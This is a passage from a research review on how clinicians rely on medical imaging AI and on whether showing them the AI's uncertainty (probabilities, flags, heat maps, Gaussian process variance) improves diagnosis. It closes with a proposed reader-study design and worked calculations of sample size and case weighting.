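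A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same 50 X-rays without seeing the labels and judged 23 to be borderline. On the other 27, the over-reliance rate was 7.8%, and the accuracy gain from AI fell from 4.9 points to 2.4, a gain that was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the borderline images, where the AI's predictions moved students' answers towards the dataset's labels. The AI's training images came from the same dataset.

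Even the type of over-reliance depended on how the researchers scored the borderline images. If these counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases of over-reliance were false alarms. If they counted as diseased, all 533 cases were missed disease. The new grades are not clearly better than the old ones, because the three readers agreed only slightly more often than chance on the full grading scale (a kappa of 0.18). Reliance rates from tasks with many borderline cases are hard to trust unless they stay similar under more than one reference standard.

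### Whether reliance is worth measuring

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to whether clinicians accept AI predictions. They have four objections:

- Clinicians can rely on an AI partly, for example by following some of its advice in urgent cases only.
- The AI often has a different role in a study than in a hospital, where it may send an alert or sort a queue instead of giving a second opinion.
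- Diagnosis is only part of the job, and a wrong AI diagnosis may still prompt a useful test.
- Clinicians find other uses for AI, such as explaining a decision to a patient or colleague.

Some of the experiments support the first and third objections. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel legally obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. They would be overriding the AI in their diagnosis but following it in their treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found something similar among radiology residents who saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. Of the cases they put in the correct diagnostic category, 19.4% still got a management plan that followed the AI. A study that scored only the category would count these cases as appropriate overrides.

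Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but use them in more realistic settings. These measures are worth keeping because accuracy alone doesn't show what needs fixing. If an AI leaves average accuracy unchanged, clinicians may have ignored it or followed it in the wrong cases, and the remedies differ. In the first prostate experiment, the radiologists lost 80 correct diagnoses through under-reliance and eight through over-reliance. A general warning that the AI might be wrong would have addressed over-reliance, the smaller problem, and perhaps made under-reliance worse.

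Asking clinicians why they changed their minds helps show how they weigh an AI's prediction. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their rating of a mammogram gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A rise in a clinician's confidence after seeing an AI's output is therefore poor evidence that the clinician looked at the image again. A study can capture much of the AI's influence by recording the diagnosis, the clinician's confidence and the planned next step before and after showing the AI's output.

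## What changes when clinicians also see the uncertainty

In 2022, the systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* found that all 22 of its studies took place in "very artificial settings". Many discarded the most uncertain predictions and showed that accuracy rose on the rest. This can show that uncertainty detects errors, but not how clinicians would act if they saw the uncertainty. The review called for studies of clinicians and AI working together in more realistic conditions. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, cited it as evidence that the benefits of such collaboration remain largely uninvestigated.

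A few experiments have shown clinicians some form of uncertainty. None of those described here can isolate its effect on diagnosis, because they either showed the uncertainty together with something else or always showed it. Three general literature searches found no experiment that showed clinicians the uncertainty of a Gaussian process (GP), though one may exist.

### Experiments with clinicians

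Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant (*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*). The radiologists diagnosed each lesion first without AI, then with a heat map of the areas that had most influenced a neural network, and finally with the network's diagnosis and its probability as well. Their accuracy at the three stages was 75.0%, 75.3% and 77.8%.

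The network classified about 73% of the lesions correctly, slightly fewer than the radiologists did. Since there were only two possible answers, it was right in just under half of the cases where it disagreed with them. Yet 64% of the changes the radiologists made were correct, so they had some sense of when to change their minds. The probability may have helped. All four said that it affected their trust, and that a probability of 70% to 80% with a plausible heat map led them to revise a diagnosis.

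But the radiologists may have switched mainly when they were unsure themselves. The diagnosis and its probability appeared together, so the experiment cannot show what the probability added. The displays always came in the same order, and Jungmann and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist who expected more information might have waited before changing an answer. The network's probability was also uncalibrated.

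Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, ran a larger experiment with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each clinician classified about 15 skin lesions as melanomas or moles, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw which features the AI had found, where they were, and whether the evidence for each was "strong" or only "some". Evidence was "strong" if the feature's temperature-scaled probability was above 0.7.

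Clinicians' average accuracy over melanomas and moles was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

The wording about evidence made no visible difference to trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, the clinicians' average trust in the AI was 6.95 when the AI had strong evidence of at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly but statistically significantly higher when the evidence was strong, at 7.82 compared with 7.69. But the gap was already 0.07 in the second round, when the clinicians had no information about the AI's certainty, so the display can explain only about 0.06 of the 0.13-point difference.

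This response may have been weak because the wording described features, not the diagnosis. The AI diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, so strong evidence of one feature was not strong evidence of melanoma. Clinicians had to work out for themselves how certain the diagnosis was.

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time in the second round and 67.9% in the third. This rise may also be chance, but there is no sign that the explanation and the certainty together protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes.

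Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, also found little response to stated confidence. In their experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. The advice came with either high (80% to 94%) or low (65% to 79%) confidence. They found no evidence that this level affected the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses or how useful they found the AI. However, high-confidence advice also came with more precise explanations, according to RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of confidence. The result also concerns the physicians' ratings, which may not reflect how accurate their diagnoses were.

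*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes an experiment in which six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy. They worked unaided, then with the AI's answer and its confidence, and finally with boxes around suspicious areas as well. They never saw the answer without the confidence, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two either.

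*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, describes a survey by Evans and colleagues in which pathologists saw which areas of an image had led to a high- or low-confidence prediction, and 70% agreed that the explanations increased their trust. Some participants in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* asked for a confidence level as well as the heat maps they were using. Clinicians evidently want this information, but these opinions do not show that they diagnose better with it. If their trust rises equally for right and wrong predictions, over-reliance gets worse.

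Some studies report how confident the AI was without testing the effect of showing that confidence to clinicians. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that in an experiment with ten readers by Song and colleagues, a language model's high confidence in its advice was associated with correct decisions by the readers. This association would probably appear even if the readers never saw the model's confidence, because models tend to be more confident on easy cases, which readers also get right on their own.

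### When the AI is wrong but its uncertainty is low

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) asked five medical experts nine questions about images of blood cells. For each image, the experts saw the AI's classification with an uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the classification. They then saw a map of the areas that contributed most to the uncertainty and said whether it had changed their confidence in the AI's answer.

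The uncertainty score comes from an extra part of the network, not from a GP. This part reconstructs the image from the classifier's features, and the score is higher when the reconstruction is poor. Reconstruction errors count for more in the areas that matter most to the classification. Wang and colleagues used a GP only as a comparison method in their computational tests, and the experts did not see its output.

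| AI's classification | Uncertainty score | Questions | Effect of the map on the experts' confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | 3 | Tended to rise |
| Wrong | High | 3 | Tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | 3 | Mixed |

Before they saw the map, the experts over-relied on the AI, agreeing with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. But the experts saw the score every time, so we cannot tell whether they would have agreed with more or fewer wrong classifications without it. Half of the wrong classifications also came with a low uncertainty score, which gave the experts a reason to accept them.

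When the AI was wrong and its uncertainty was low, the map increased the experts' confidence in 4 of 15 answers. In all four, the experts explained that the map matched their own sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues see this as a partial explanation of the mixed result. It is worrying because confirmation that an image is hard to classify should not make anyone more confident in the classification. The experts may have come to trust the AI because its uncertainty resembled their own.

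None of the nine questions included a correct AI answer with high uncertainty. A warning is most likely to do harm in such cases, because it could lead a clinician to override a correct diagnosis. These cases can be common. For example, if an AI misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 slides, and a warning flags 40 of these along with 190 of the 950 correct diagnoses, then 190 of the 230 flagged diagnoses are correct.

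| | AI right | AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| No flag | 760 | 10 | 1.3% |

The flag catches 80% of the errors, but the AI is right on five out of six flagged slides. A pathologist who overrode every flagged diagnosis would correct 40 wrong diagnoses and change 190 correct ones to wrong ones. The flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a slide rather than to choose the other diagnosis. The ten errors without a flag are harder to deal with, because a pathologist who knows that only 1.3% of unflagged diagnoses are wrong may check them less carefully.

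The next table lists the experiments in which clinicians saw some measure of an AI's certainty.

| Study | Readers | Measure on display | Why its effect is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungmann and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Probability of the diagnosis | Appeared together with the diagnosis |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | "Strong" or "some" evidence | Appeared together with explanations |
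| Prinster and colleagues | 220 physicians | High or low confidence | Varied together with the precision of explanations |
| *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* | 6 ophthalmologists | Confidence in the answer | Appeared together with the answer |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 medical experts | Uncertainty score | On display for every image |

### An AI agent did better with a flag than with numbers

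Hauke and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a classifier's uncertainty to an AI agent based on the language model GPT-5.1, rather than to clinicians. The classifier checked 500 chest X-rays for eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured its uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. For each finding, the agent could accept the classifier's answer or order a further step, such as a radiologist's second reading.

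In one condition, the agent received the probability and its standard deviation, along with figures showing the usual range of that standard deviation. In another, it received a flag that read "elevated risk" or "normal". It caught 63% of the classifier's errors with the numbers and 79% with the flag.

The difference was largest for the half of the findings with the highest uncertainty. The agent accepted a wrong answer on 8.5% of these with the numbers and on 2.7% with the flag. But the flag also made the agent more cautious, so it ordered a further step for 84% of these findings instead of 66% and accepted 16% of the answers instead of 34%. Accepting fewer answers without choosing them any better would have cut the 8.5% to about 4.0%. Only the remaining fall to 2.7% came from choosing better which answers to accept.

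The extra caution would add a lot of work for radiologists in a hospital. On average, four of the eight findings on each X-ray belong to the uncertain half, and the agent ordered further steps for 84% of these uncertain findings, or more than three per X-ray. One second reading could cover several findings, but radiologists would probably still have to reread most of the X-rays.

The flag also contained information that the numbers lacked. To build it, Hauke and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on a separate set of X-rays to predict the classifier's errors from the probability and standard deviation. The agent with the raw numbers had information about their usual range but not about how they related to errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the flag helped because its format was simpler or because the numbers had already been interpreted.

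A flag based on the probability alone helped the agent catch 11 percentage points more errors than the raw probability did. Adding the dropout uncertainty mattered less. It raised the chance that a random error ranked above a random correct answer from 0.74 to 0.77.

Clinicians would plausibly also do better with a flag. Few of them could say whether a standard deviation of 0.08 is large, and for a GP the answer depends on the kernel's amplitude. But an agent's behaviour can't confirm this. A clinician has their own opinion of the image, may tire of flags that are usually false alarms, and may worry about liability for ignoring one. Any of these could make clinicians follow the flag less closely than the agent did, or order even more tests. Hauke and colleagues leave validation with clinicians to future work.

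### Forms of display

The experiments with clinicians did not compare different displays of the same uncertainty, so the choice of display rests mostly on reasoning about what each display would lead a clinician to do.

| Form | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Tumour, 72%" | Does not distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones |
| Interval | "Tumour, 72% (27% to 99%)" | Clinicians allow for the same uncertainty twice |
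| Category | "Some evidence of tumour" | Cases just either side of a cut-off look very different |
| Flag | "Check this case" | False alarms, and false reassurance when there is no flag |
| Heat map | Colours over the uncertain areas | Hides the tissue or draws attention to the wrong place |
| Set of diagnoses | "Melanoma or mole" | Clinicians stop considering diagnoses outside the set |

A probability may be easier to use when stated as a frequency, such as "of 100 slides with this score, 72 contain tumour". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which a frequency format helped users adjust their reliance on the AI more appropriately. It also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A frequency statement is true only if the classifier is calibrated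 on local patients, so a hospital would have to check the calibration first.

An interval is the most direct way to show a GP's uncertainty, but it is easy to misuse. The 72% in the table already accounts for the uncertainty, so a pathologist who sees the wide interval and lowers the 72% to 60% counts the uncertainty twice. The interval is more useful for deciding whether to get more information, such as another stain or a colleague's opinion.

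van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, recommend categories in the form of traffic-light colours. Their example is a model that predicts the risk grade of tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, from two features of a CT scan. It measures uncertainty by a patient's distance from the training patients, which is close to what a GP does. They fear that clinicians would turn a numerical score into a "magic cutoff". In PET scans, for example, a fixed uptake value of 2.5 is a classic threshold for separating benign from malignant tumours, even though uptake also depends on the scanner and the patient's blood sugar.

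Traffic lights also need cut-offs, so they don't avoid this problem. With them, the developer and the hospital choose the cut-offs, based on local data and the consequences of a misdiagnosis. This is the approach advised by van Daalen and colleagues, who do not test the colours with readers. It is probably better than leaving each clinician to choose their own cut-off.

In *Position Paper*, Fan (2025) suggests overlays for radiology that show the uncertainty of each pixel. However, the dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues found that heat maps hid the lesion and forced them to switch between two images, so the experiment used outlines instead. Clinicians might also confuse a map of uncertainty with a map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis. Jungmann and colleagues tested a map of influence, and 55% of the changes that radiologists made after seeing only the map were wrong.

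A conformal prediction set lists the diagnoses that remain plausible, which can help a clinician choose the next test. When only two diagnoses are possible, a set containing both gives the clinician no more information than a flag marking the case as uncertain. None of the clinicians in these experiments saw conformal prediction sets.

A display can also show why a prediction is uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty score of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist responded that the model needed data on how much he smoked. A display for a GP on image features could do the same by showing the most similar training images with their diagnoses. If even the closest ones look different from the patient's slide, the pathologist can see that the training data contain nothing like it.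 If they resemble the slide but have conflicting diagnoses, the slide is ambiguous.

### A reader study that would answer the question

A decisive study would use a single GP classifier and one set of cases, and compare three displays:

1. The AI's diagnosis alone.
2. The diagnosis, with a flag on cases whose probability is close to 50%.
3. The diagnosis, with a flag on cases with a high latent variance.

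The diagnosis is the same in all three displays. The two flags should look identical and mark the same number of cases, so that any difference in results can only come from which cases they mark. If the study compared a numerical probability with a variance flag, it could not tell whether a difference came from the information or its format.

Each clinician would read every case once, in three blocks with one display each. The block order and the cases in each block would be random. In the experiments by Jungmann, Chanda and their colleagues, the fullest display always came last, so practice may have contributed to the results. Blocks are better than changing the display from case to case, because a clinician who is used to flags may take a missing flag as reassurance even when flags are switched off.

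For each case, the clinician would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Clinicians may be reluctant to change a diagnosis they have recorded, but that reluctance should be about equal in all three blocks. Comparing readings made weeks apart would add a lot of noise. In Jungmann and colleagues' study, radiologists classified the same lesions twice without AI, six weeks apart, and their agreement with their own earlier answers was fair to moderate (kappa 0.31 to 0.60). If they called about half the lesions malignant each time, they changed between 20% and 35% of their answers.

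#### Which cases to include

The cases should include right and wrong AI diagnoses, each with and without a flag. Confidently wrong diagnoses are essential because they show whether clinicians check less carefully when there is no warning. Some images should also come from another scanner or show diseases missing from the training data, since a GP's variance should be more useful than its probability there. Jungmann and colleagues left out such images, and Chanda and colleagues took their training and test images from the same public collection. The study also needs many cases that one flag marks and the other does not, because only those can show which flag is better.

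A study cannot measure over-reliance if the AI is too accurate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance raised pathologists' accuracy by 7.5 to 10.1 percentage points, but the model was 100% accurate on some tasks, so it gave no wrong answers there that could mislead them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. Radiologists who see that many mistakes may start to distrust the AI. A test set in which the AI is wrong on about a quarter of cases would be a reasonable compromise.

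Even then, the results need weighting to match clinical practice. The next table shows what would happen with the same 1,000 slides if the effect of a flag depended on the type of case.

| Type of case | Slides per 1,000 | Change in clinicians' accuracy | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, no flag | 760 | None | 0 |
| AI right, flag | 190 | −3 points | −5.7 |
| AI wrong, flag | 40 | +20 points | +8.0 |
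| AI wrong, no flag | 10 | −10 points | −1.0 |

The net gain is 1.3 correct diagnoses per 1,000 slides. A study with equal numbers of each type that averaged its results would report a gain of 1.75 percentage points, or 17.5 per 1,000, overstating the display's benefit more than tenfold.

#### What to measure

The main result should be the weighted accuracy of the final diagnoses, with missed cancers and false alarms counted separately. The study should also record whether each override was right. The lung pathology trial counts a case as harm only if the pathologist was right without AI, the AI was wrong, and the pathologist adopted its wrong answer. A study of warnings also needs to count cases in which the AI was right and the clinician rejected its answer after seeing a flag.

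Reading time matters because a flag is supposed to make clinicians look longer. If it adds 20 seconds to each of the 230 flagged slides, reading 1,000 slides takes 77 minutes longer and yields 1.3 more correct diagnoses. Shorter times on unflagged slides would offset some of the extra time, but could also mean that clinicians search less carefully. Eye tracking can help show whether they do. In what appears to be the same mammography experiment, false-negative suggestions lowered median sensitivity by 32 percentage points and reduced how often radiologists fixed their gaze, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

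The study should also report how many cases each flag marks. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* recommends that diagnostic studies report how often outputs are uncertain.

#### How many clinicians it needs

Suppose clinicians are right on 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and a flag would raise this to 60%. A study needs about 385 readings of such cases per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each clinician reads 120 cases and the AI is wrong on 30 of them, each clinician contributes ten such readings per display, so the study needs about 39 clinicians.

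This is a minimum, because different clinicians' answers to the same case tend to be similar. Comparing the two flags would take even more readings, because they differ on only some cases. These numbers are still achievable. Chanda and colleagues recruited 116 clinicians, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists in a randomised experiment on forms of explanation (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

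If flags based on the predicted probability improved diagnoses as much as flags based on the GP's variance, a hospital could use the probability alone. If the variance flags helped only with unfamiliar images, the hospital could keep them for those. If neither kind helped, clinicians would be better off without them, even if the uncertainty predicted errors well.
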